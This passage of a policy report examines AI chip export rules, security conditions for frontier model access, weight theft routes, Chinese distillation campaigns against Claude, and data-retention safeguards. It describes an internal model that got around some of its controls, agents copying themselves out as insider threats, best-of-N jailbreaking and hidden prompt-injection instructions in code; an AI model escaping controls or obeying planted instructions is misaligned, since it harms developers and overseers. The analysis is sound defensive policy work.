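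In a newer case, US officials so far only suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. A headline published with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts chip sales to China linked to a former Megaspeed executive at more than $7 billion. That figure is the value of sales, so it cannot simply be added to an estimate of smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over ties to the same person. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the remote access rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

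### Published rules or negotiated terms

The case for negotiating with each buyer goes roughly like this:

1. The risk from a data centre depends on details such as its owners, customers and host government.
2. Officials can learn more about these from one buyer than they can foresee in a rule for everyone.
3. They will use what they learn to demand suitable security.
4. So negotiated terms protect chips better than published rules.

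Premise 2 is plausible, because two data centres can hold the same certificate even if one has a landlord with close ties to the Chinese military. Premise 3 is the weak one, because officials also want investment, sales and good relations. A negotiator who hopes the UAE will pay for American data centres has a reason to be lenient about the UAE's security. There is no public evidence that this happened, but there probably wouldn't be any even if it had, because the terms are secret.

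Negotiating each deal gives the United States more bargaining power in one respect, because it can ask a rich buyer for things that no general rule could demand. A published minimum can also strengthen its position, because a buyer gains nothing by pressing for a waiver of FedRAMP High if the official has no authority to grant one.

Published rules are usually more predictable than conditions set deal by deal. Under the diffusion framework, a Polish company could work out how many chips it could buy and what it had to secure first. But the government abandoned the framework, so a company that had spent heavily on compliance lost the benefit it expected. The January rule for China falls between the two approaches. Its conditions are public, but an exporter that meets all of them gets only a review, and the bureau can still refuse.

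The strongest argument for published rules is that outsiders can find their mistakes, whereas nobody can examine the Gulf security terms in this way. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November rule gives no country-by-country evidence for singling out Singapore, Brazil and three other countries. Morrison Foerster consider the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable. The Bureau of Industry and Security even disclosed, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

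A government can publish the security standard it requires without helping thieves. The diffusion framework, for example, named FedRAMP High without revealing the layout of any data centre.

### China's draft list

China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on machines abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. The diffusion framework similarly distinguished between model weights and hosted access.

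China's commerce ministry says that preventing misuse is one aim of the controls and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, so the controls would not apply to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public. New open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese companies must register in advance any exports of the technologies listed in the draft until the final list takes effect.

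## Do the conditions protect model weights?

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, so the case for protecting them before a theft is easy to make. Applied to security conditions, it runs as follows:

1. A thief can reach a model's weights only by a limited set of routes.
2. Security conditions close those routes or make them too costly.
3. No cheaper route leads to the same abilities.
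4. So the conditions keep those abilities away from people who would misuse them.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still fail to contain the model's abilities if outsiders can get similar abilities some other way.

### The routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, lists 38 ways to steal weights, most of which follow one of five routes. An outsider can break into the developer's network. An employee or contractor can copy the weights or help someone else do it. A cloud company that hosts the weights can misuse its control of the machines, perhaps because its government forces it to. Someone can enter the building and take or tamper with equipment. A supplier can deliver chips or software that an attacker has compromised.

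The developer's own AI agents are a newer route by which weights could leave. Developers let models write code and run experiments on internal systems, sometimes the same systems used to train and run other models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that such a model could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused access to an internal model that had got around some of its controls. That falls far short of smuggling weights out of a data centre, but screening staff does not reduce the risk from AI agents.

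The table shows which conditions act on each route:

| Route | Conditions on customers | Conditions on hosts | Conditions on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Slight effect | Strong logins, monitoring, limits on outbound data | The same, and fewer copies of the weights |
| Insiders | None | Staff screening, prompt removal of access | Approval by two people, insider-threat programme |
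| The hosting company | None | Ownership checks, outside audits | Careful choice of host, confidential computing |
| Physical access | None | Guards, visitor records | The same at its own sites, and no personal devices near the machines |
| Compromised suppliers | None | Checks for counterfeit parts | Testing and signing code |
| The developer's AI agents | None | Limits on outbound data | Isolation, monitoring, narrow permissions |

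Security conditions on customers do little to protect model weights because customers of a hosted model never hold them. Access tiers may help a little indirectly, by keeping the models that are most permissive about hacking from a gang that would use them to attack the developer.

The conditions that matter for weights are those on hosts and developers, and few governments impose them. The diffusion framework would have required hosts in many countries to meet security standards before storing controlled weights. In May 2025, before those standards applied, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework, and it later repealed the standards. The department's terms for the Gulf data centres are secret. The EU's code of practice asks developers to protect unreleased weights. The leading developers also have their own policies, which outsiders mostly have to take on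 trust.

Premise 2 is therefore doubtful as a description of current practice, particularly for attacks by states, which protection at about SL3 is not designed to stop. Some routes of attack are also hard for a company to block alone. For example, a private employer can check an applicant's references but cannot see what an intelligence service knows about them. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to government vetting of staff and government test attacks, which would help even without a new legal standard.

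### Slowing the weights on their way out

Weights are very large files, which gives defenders an advantage they lack with passwords or source code. If a developer limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, a thief who has broken in still needs time to get them out.

Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Its weights occupy a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time to move them is

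time = size in bits ÷ bits per second.

The transfer takes about nine days at 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. At 1 gigabit per second, it takes a little over two hours.

The delay is useful only if somebody notices the theft in the meantime. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that defenders have a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief each day. The thief then finishes a transfer of *T* days unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With a 10% daily chance of detection, chosen here only for illustration, the limit makes a large difference:

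| Outbound limit | Time to move one terabyte | Chance of catching the thief first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | Over 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 62% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 9% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours | 1% |

These figures are optimistic, because Brown and colleagues found in tests on small models that a thief could compress weights much further than developers normally do and still recover most of the performance.

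A developer has to set the limit high enough to send customers their answers. Ten pages of 500 words come to roughly 30 kilobytes, so sending that much text to each of a million customers every day would take an average of 2.8 megabits per second. For a billion customers, it would take 2.8 gigabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in under an hour. A very large service would therefore have to limit groups of machines separately instead of relying on one company-wide limit. Images, voice and video need far more capacity than text.

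A limit on transfer speed delays the developer's engineers as much as a thief. They can't wait nine days to copy a new model to a second data centre, so they need a faster connection and strict rules about who may use it. That connection then becomes the obvious target. Enforcing the limit in hardware, as RAND's SL4 requires, makes it harder for an intruder to raise it by changing a setting.

Limits on outbound data also don't stop someone from carrying model weights out of the building on a drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, which is why RAND's stricter security levels control the devices people bring near the machines.

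Developers can also prepare for these protections to fail. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights that would help a developer prove where a stolen copy came from, and found it cheap and reasonably robust. The mark could support a court case or sanctions against a company that sold the model, but it would be of little use against an intelligence agency that ran the copy in private.

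### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. But a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machine might then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during this stage. The processor sets aside a part of the machine that no other software can read, not even the software the owner uses to manage the machine.

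Suppose an American developer wants to run a model in a Polish company's data centre. It sends the weights encrypted and keeps the key. The data centre's processor produces a signed report of what software is running in its protected area. The developer checks that the report comes from a genuine chip and that the software is the version it approved, and only then sends the key. Engineers call this report an attestation too, although the chip signs it rather than a manager at the data centre.

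If this works, the Polish company can run the model without being able to read its weights. The developer no longer has to trust every administrator in Warsaw, although it still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved software.

In 2025, academic teams presented two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that broke these protections on server processors from Intel and AMD. Both attacks required physical access to the machine, so the protections depend heavily on the physical security of the building. The equipment for each attack cost less than $1,000. The TEE.fail team could also forge the signed reports, which undermined the check on Nvidia's AI chips as well. Intel and AMD responded that the technology was not designed to prevent physical attacks.

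That is a serious gap when the host itself is the suspect, because the host has physical access every day. Confidential computing works much better against a remote intruder or a single dishonest administrator. It does not replace guards, visitor records and ownership checks. A developer that fears the host's government might do better not to send the weights.

### Known thefts and leaks

The best-known leaks of weights happened after a developer gave copies to outsiders. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its older models. In both cases the developer chose the recipients but then depended on the discretion of everyone who could reach the files, a problem that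 hosted access avoids.

Other intruders and at least one insider have taken information about AI systems. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private details of its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software, and a jury later convicted him. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 used the model, but no one has reported that they obtained its weights.

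There is no widely reported case of anyone breaking into a leading developer and stealing the weights of its best model. This is weak evidence that the defences work, because a spy agency would want to keep such a theft secret, and the developer might not notice it or might choose not to announce it. Even if thefts are rare, the reason may be that rivals have found an easier way to get much of what they want.

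### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a stronger model, a company writes many questions or tasks, collects the model's answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The original technique, from 2015, trained the weaker model to match the probabilities that the stronger one assigned to its possible outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that today's version is closer to using the stronger model as a source of training text. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

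Allegations of unauthorised copying go back to at least 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

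The numbers Anthropic reported later were much larger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
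| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. The other two companies got answers indirectly. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, probably to collect customers' conversations with them.

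The counts in the table measure unauthorised use better than they measure how much these companies' models learned, because not every exchange became training material. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to serve paying customers, secretly forwarding some of their requests and passing off the answers as their own models' work. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to tidy up answers it had already collected.

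Anthropic competes with all of these companies and is the only source for most of the numbers. The US government supports the general accusation. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of their AI strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, as TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports.

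### Is distillation a substitute for theft?

Unlike a company that steals a model's weights, which can run the model at once, a company that distils it still has to build and train its own. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total about 150 billion tokens, compared with the 7 trillion Alibaba used to train Qwen2, a much older model. Even a huge campaign therefore supplies only a small part of a large model's training data, though that part may be especially valuable.

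People who study Chinese AI disagree about how valuable distillation (training on another model's answers) is to Chinese labs. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress or that losing them would do much damage. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects only a temporary setback if distillation stopped. It expects the setback to be worst for the independent companies and milder for the big technology firms, which have plenty of their own data.

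Anthropic's view is very different. In its own research, fewer exchanges than these companies collected significantly improved coding, reasoning and work as an agent. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has not published enough detail for outsiders to check this, but it is plausible because better general reasoning helps with most tasks.

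The gap in computing power is some evidence for Anthropic's side. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was only about half a year behind the best closed models. Copying would help explain how a company with so much less computing power stayed so close, but so would good engineering, and the public evidence isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

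The White House said in April 2026 that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals and only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and gave the cyber skills of GLM 5.1 as an example. Kimi K3.1 Pro later performed about as well as Mythos 5 on several simulated networks, which makes the White House's claim look even weaker. According to the September advisory, Moonshot had used Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, to train its Kimi K3 models. That doesn't prove that the copying produced Kimi's hacking skills, but it means Moonshot could have learned from the same underlying model without getting past the access restrictions on Mythos 5.

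Premise 3 is therefore probably false for a large AI company that wants abilities close to those of a public model. Distillation is slower and less complete than theft, but it requires no break-in or bribed employee. A criminal gang with a few computers, by contrast, can't train a frontier model from millions of answers. But it can wait for someone else to do so and publish the weights, so guarding the original weights well delays the gang by some months.

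### Whether identity checks slowed the copying

Identity conditions seem like the natural defence, since the companies used false accounts. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which were the most common ways to set up fraudulent accounts. The abuse of research programmes complicates the case for access tiers, because impostors can also apply to a special programme for trusted researchers. Anthropic also requires some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resold access, and bans those who fail.

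The copying continued on a larger scale. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some of the increase since February may reflect better detection, so the totals don't prove that the checks failed, but they make it hard to argue that the checks solved the problem.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) explains why. The AI companies are only some of the customers of a large grey market that sells American models to people in China, including students, professors and programmers. Resellers can charge 70% to 90% below the official price, partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations. To get past identity checks, they use forged documents or recruit people abroad to complete the checks for them. ChinaTalk similarly found that each new control, even live biometric checks, had led to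 a new business in evading it.

A better identity check would not fix the part of this trade that relies on real people, because the account holder may be who they claim to be while the answers go to a company the provider has never heard of. Only monitoring can detect this failure of the use conditions. Anthropic looks for many accounts that behave alike and tries to trace them to one organisation so that it can ban them together. It has also made Claude summarise its reasoning, which leaves less for a copier to learn from.

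Such defences can harm honest customers. The September advisory suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. TNW objects that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know. Blocking the account would at least give the customer a decision to appeal.

There is better evidence for tighter access limits and stronger safeguards. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are available only to approved customers. Millions of unusual requests would be easy to spot among a few hundred known organisations. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. The conditions protected Fable,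 but Zhipu could still copy from other models.

Uren notes that the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos would probably have stopped the copying of those models, but only because nobody could use them. Without a shutdown, the US government could punish the companies that benefit from copying. Anthropic has suggested penalties and noted that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. But Uren reports that the administration held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

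Guarding weights still matters, because distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query. If a model exists only on the company's research machines, someone who wants its abilities early would have to steal the weights or the research behind them. Such models may be more capable than anything on sale, and some have no safeguards. Conditions on developers can therefore make the most difference by protecting internal models, but a developer first has to know which internal models it has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that some internal versions may never undergo a safety evaluation, because nobody plans to release them, and proposes that each company keep a full inventory and assess what a thief could do with each model.

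## Do the conditions protect customers' sensitive workloads?

Security specialists divide protection into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records, confidentiality means outsiders can't read the records, integrity means nobody can tamper with the summaries, and availability means the model works when a doctor needs it. Providers designed their access conditions mainly to prevent misuse, and some of these conditions weaken the hospital's own protection.

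### Why providers want to keep prompts

Many business customers used to have zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider discards prompts and answers once the model has replied. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR by default for its most capable models. It now keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this rule applies to all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including the later 5.1 and 5.2 versions, and the old terms still apply to other Claude models.

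The argument for the rule has three premises:

1. Some serious misuse becomes visible only across many requests.
2. To detect it, somebody has to store the requests so that software can compare them.
3. That somebody has to be the provider.
4. So customers must let the provider keep their data.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* supports premise 1 with the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. For example, if each variation had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeded would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A filter that judges each request separately can't detect the series.

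Premise 2 is slightly too strong. A provider could catch a crude attack of this kind by counting each account's blocked requests, without storing any of the text. But counting would do little to catch a spy who splits an operation into innocent-looking tasks and spreads them over several accounts. Storing the text can also help the customer. Some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from businesses, and their use is hard to detect without a record of how the business normally uses the model.

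By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained data. If automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and each access goes into a log that they cannot change. Anthropic can keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

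When a bank does security work, the prompts it most wants to keep private, about ways into its own payment system, may be the ones Anthropic's software is most likely to flag. Anthropic could keep flagged prompts about 24 times as long as unflagged ones.

Storing customers' data exposes it to theft and court orders. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it did not store their data. Some organisations avoided Fable 5 because of Anthropic's retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models with private questions, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

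### Storing the logs with the customer

Anthropic has since largely given up premise 3 for eligible customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, known as EFS, that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this data and sends any alerts to the customer. The customer can also hold the encryption key, in which case its cloud provider's audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with it, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*

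Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, and announced it in September. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that EFS entered public beta in November.

OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default and offers ZDR to customers it approves. In August it previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The two companies' terms now include these arrangements:

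| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard terms for its most capable models | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, EFS | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's staff; OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the problem |
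| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI's reviewers |

OpenAI can move a ZDR customer to either of the last two arrangements for particular models after giving written notice. It can impose Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Even under ZDR, it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so staff can review and report them.

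The DeepLearning.AI article objects that a provider's systems may still see data that its employees can't. The provider's software still has to decrypt and read the prompts, wherever they are. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or explained whether someone suing the provider could obtain logs held by a customer. EFS therefore reduces the number of people and places a bank has to trust, but the bank still has to trust Anthropic's software.

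EFS also changes which kinds of misuse the monitoring can catch, because alerts go to the customer. This helps if a gang takes over a hospital's account, since the hospital's security team is best placed to recognise the intruder, but a dishonest firm would receive the alerts about its own misuse. Anthropic can still block individual requests as they arrive, and it decides which organisations are eligible. OpenAI's version is somewhat stronger against a dishonest firm, because OpenAI learns what type of activity its software found and can act on it.

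The extra privacy creates more work and expense for customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. Its cloud provider also bills it for storing and moving the logs.

Some features also stop working. Under EFS, Anthropic's interface rejects new batches, which would be a convenient way to scan a large program. Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns that other features still work but fall outside the agreement. If an engineer uploads code through the separate file service, the system might not block the upload, and Anthropic keeps a copy until someone deletes it or it expires.

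For health data, a hospital can sign a HIPAA agreement with Anthropic that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion. Here the interface does reject most features that the agreement doesn't cover, which protects a hospital from an employee's mistake better than a warning in a manual would.

### What the cyber programmes require

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, which provides its three access tiers, unless an organisation already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Those organisations can use the programme with ZDR, but only for their own security work. Anthropic has also offered eligible customers temporary ZDR for internal business applications on the Fable models while it introduces EFS. It can change or withdraw that offer, including in response to misuse. In October, it promised to offer EFS to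 members of the cyber programme once it was generally available.

OpenAI says that approval for Daybreak, its cyber programme, does not include ZDR. A customer that has ZDR must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both normally require some form of monitoring across requests for access to their most sensitive models, although Anthropic still grants exceptions.

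### Government clouds and disconnected machines

Some organisations have rules about where their data may go. OpenAI lets customers choose a storage region, and charges 10% more for this on newer models. It can also process requests locally in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, but in the other seven regions, including Britain and Japan, it may process the data elsewhere. Local storage can satisfy a regulator, but an American court could probably still order OpenAI, an American company, to hand over the data.

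Government agencies can use a government cloud, a separate set of data centres that meets official standards such as FedRAMP High and often restricts who may work there. Classified work generally needs machines with no connection to the public internet. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 in a cloud cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run Gemini models in a customer's own building with no outside connection.

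These deployments protect the customer's data well, partly because they make it hard for the developer to see anything. When an employee of a disconnected agency misuses the model, the developer will know only if the agency discovers the misuse and reports it. The developer also cannot ban the employee's account remotely, and somebody has to carry an update into the building to repair a weak safeguard.

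A lack of oversight can limit access even on connected machines. In October, Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, did not yet support the human review of automated flags that Anthropic's cyber programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations with a retention exemption.

Disconnected deployments also put the weights at greater risk, because each site needs its own copy. The site's administrators can physically reach the machines, and confidential computing has not reliably withstood physical attacks. The risk depends on the site, since an intelligence agency may guard its building better than the developer guards its own, while a regional hospital may keep its servers in a room that cleaners can enter. A developer therefore has good reason to refuse a disconnected deployment to the hospital even if it accepts the agency's request,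 which it also has good reason to do.

### Hijacked accounts and agents

An attacker who takes over an account may be able to change code and data as well as read them. For example, if a bank lets an AI agent edit its payment code, an attacker who controls the agent's account could make the agent remove the check that stops a customer from spending the same money twice.

The login and key rules make account takeovers harder. When an individual Daybreak member registers the required hardware key, OpenAI checks signed information from the key identifying the device model, so the member can't pass off a passkey saved on a phone as a hardware key. Anthropic advises customers to keep each access tier in a separate workspace, role or cloud account, which limits what one hijacked account can reach.

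An attacker may not need an account. Programs often include code written by outsiders, and an attacker can hide instructions to AI agents in it. An agent that reads the code might follow them and send the bank's files to the attacker. Outbound network controls can block the transfer if the attacker's address is not on the approved list. But a hosted agent must be able to reach its provider, so an attacker with an account at the same provider might have the files sent to that account.

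Network controls also don't stop a misled agent from damaging code it is allowed to edit. The bank can prevent that by giving the agent a read-only copy and having an engineer approve each change. The controls Anthropic lists for its tiers include neither measure and focus on keeping the wrong people away from the model.

Safeguards can affect the results too. OpenAI's system sometimes sends a risky-looking request to a fallback model and displays a message about it. A person will probably notice the message, but an automated scan might ignore it, and the bank could then mistake a weaker model's failure to find flaws for evidence that the code is safe.

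### Losing access overnight

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers had done nothing wrong and had no time to prepare. RUSI draws the lesson that users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wishes. Most interruptions have more ordinary causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The customer's security lapses | An individual who turns off OpenAI's stronger account protection can lose Daybreak access and must reapply |
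| A user loses a key | Recovering an account with a saved recovery key involves a 48-hour wait |
| The provider suspects misuse | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies |
| The provider makes a mistake | OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue members after an error in its own verification process and asked them to reapply |
| The provider retires a model | OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its programming interface on 1 February 2027 |

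A bank that uses a model to scan its code every month can usually go two weeks without it, but would suffer much more if it lost the model while responding to a break-in. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records at admission would have a problem within minutes of losing it, unless staff could read the records themselves in time.

Contracts offer limited protection. They can provide for notice, refunds or help with switching, but a refund doesn't restore a service that summarises patients' records. OpenAI warns that no purchase or commercial agreement guarantees Daybreak access. RUSI notes a stronger promise from Microsoft, which pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services in Europe. A lawsuit might deter such an order or eventually overturn it, but many court cases last longer than the June restrictions, which Commerce lifted after 18 days.

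Fallback models help more, as long as the same event doesn't disable them too. The June directive didn't restrict Anthropic's older models, so a hospital that had already tested Opus 4.8 could have switched to it. If Anthropic banned the hospital's whole account, a second provider would be a better fallback. But the US government can restrict both providers if both are American, and that month it restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

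An open-weight model on the customer's own machines avoids both problems, since nobody can withdraw it remotely. Prompts also stay on those machines. But the customer has to buy and secure the hardware and keep staff who can run it. For security work, the loss of quality may now be small, given how well Kimi K3.1 Pro performed against Mythos 5. The customer still needs to test the fallback in advance, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

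### A bank scans its payment code

Imagine that a bank gets Defense Access and uses Mythos 5.2 to look for flaws in the code that moves its customers' money. It accepts Anthropic's standard 30-day retention. Compared with using the same model without any security or retention conditions, its risks change as follows:

| Risk | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal tricks an engineer into giving up a login and reads the findings | Lowered | Multifactor login helps now, and phishing-resistant login, required from 15 December, will help more |
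| A criminal finds an API key in old code | Lowered | The key expires within seven days |
| A criminal attacks the bank through another customer's Mythos account | Lowered | Other customers must protect their accounts too |
| A dishonest engineer sells the findings | Unchanged | The engineer has a valid login, and this tier requires no background checks |
| Hidden instructions in outside code mislead the model | Unchanged | This tier requires no outbound network controls |
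| The model misses a serious flaw | Unchanged | Security conditions don't make the model more accurate |
| Someone steals the findings from Anthropic, or a court demands them | Raised | Anthropic holds a copy for at least 30 days |
| The bank loses the model halfway through | Raised | It now depends on continued approval as well as a working service |

The bank can reduce both of the increased risks. If it moves the logs to its own cloud account under EFS, a thief has to break into the bank's systems instead of Anthropic's. That account may already hold the payment code, so another copy of the code there adds less risk than a copy elsewhere. But the findings are more useful to a thief than the code alone because they point to its flaws, so the bank needs to restrict who can read the logs, including among the staff who handle alerts.

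To guard against losing access to the model, the bank can save its findings as it goes and test an open-weight model on part of the same code. It can also remove live passwords and keys from the code before the scan, so that a leak reveals flaws but no working credentials. Fixing the flaws quickly also helps, because stolen findings are much less useful to a thief once the bank has repaired the flaws they describe.

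## Who is left outside: small organisations, other countries and independent evaluators

A large bank can usually meet a provider's security conditions if it decides the model is worth the effort, but a testing firm with two staff may not be able to afford them. A French hospital may meet every condition and still lose access because of a US government decision. Independent evaluators have a different problem, because they may need to see parts of a model that no customer sees.

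### What the conditions cost a small organisation

Some security costs rise with the number of staff, while others hardly change. Suppose a hardware login key costs $50 and an outside audit costs $30,000. A testing firm with 75 staff would pay $450 per person for both, while a firm with two would pay $15,050 per person. Network controls and managed devices also have a fixed cost, because someone has to set them up however few laptops there are.

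Anthropic lets small testing firms skip the audit if they have been publicly credited with finding a flaw. But Red Team Access still requires company-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks, so the partners in a two-person firm would have to arrange background checks on each other.

The conditions are much lighter for people who only want to defend their own systems. A volunteer who maintains an open-source program can apply as an individual for Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, and mainly needs proof of identity and a strong login. A freelancer who writes exploits must apply as an organisation for the tiers meant for that work.

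Anthropic's credits for open-source projects cover use of the model, but not the laptops or staff time that the conditions require. A small water company can use a managed service without meeting the strictest conditions itself. But this doesn't help a small testing firm, whose business is doing the security work.

RUSI warns that attention to frontier models may lead organisations to neglect basic measures such as strong logins and resistance to phishing. A clinic that introduces phishing-resistant logins to qualify for Mythos will be safer even if Anthropic turns it down. The conditions therefore probably do the most harm to small security firms, which could lose clients to larger competitors with better tools. Providers could show how serious this harm is by publishing how many applicants of each size they refuse.

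### How other countries got access, and lost it

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's directive barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, however well they protected their accounts.

Soon afterwards, European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian, and President Macron also met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the directive and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. There is no public sign that any foreign government had a part in the agreement that ended the restrictions at the end of June.

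Britain has had more success in getting access for testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In 2026 the institute also tested Mythos Preview and the safeguards on Fable 5. Developers presumably cooperate partly because the institute finds problems they want to fix. This arrangement gives British companies no access, and the wording of the June directive covered British government testers too.

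The EU's AI Office has a legal right to evaluate models, but RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The UAE and Saudi Arabia negotiated with Washington for chips and also have their own models, including Falcon and ALLaM.

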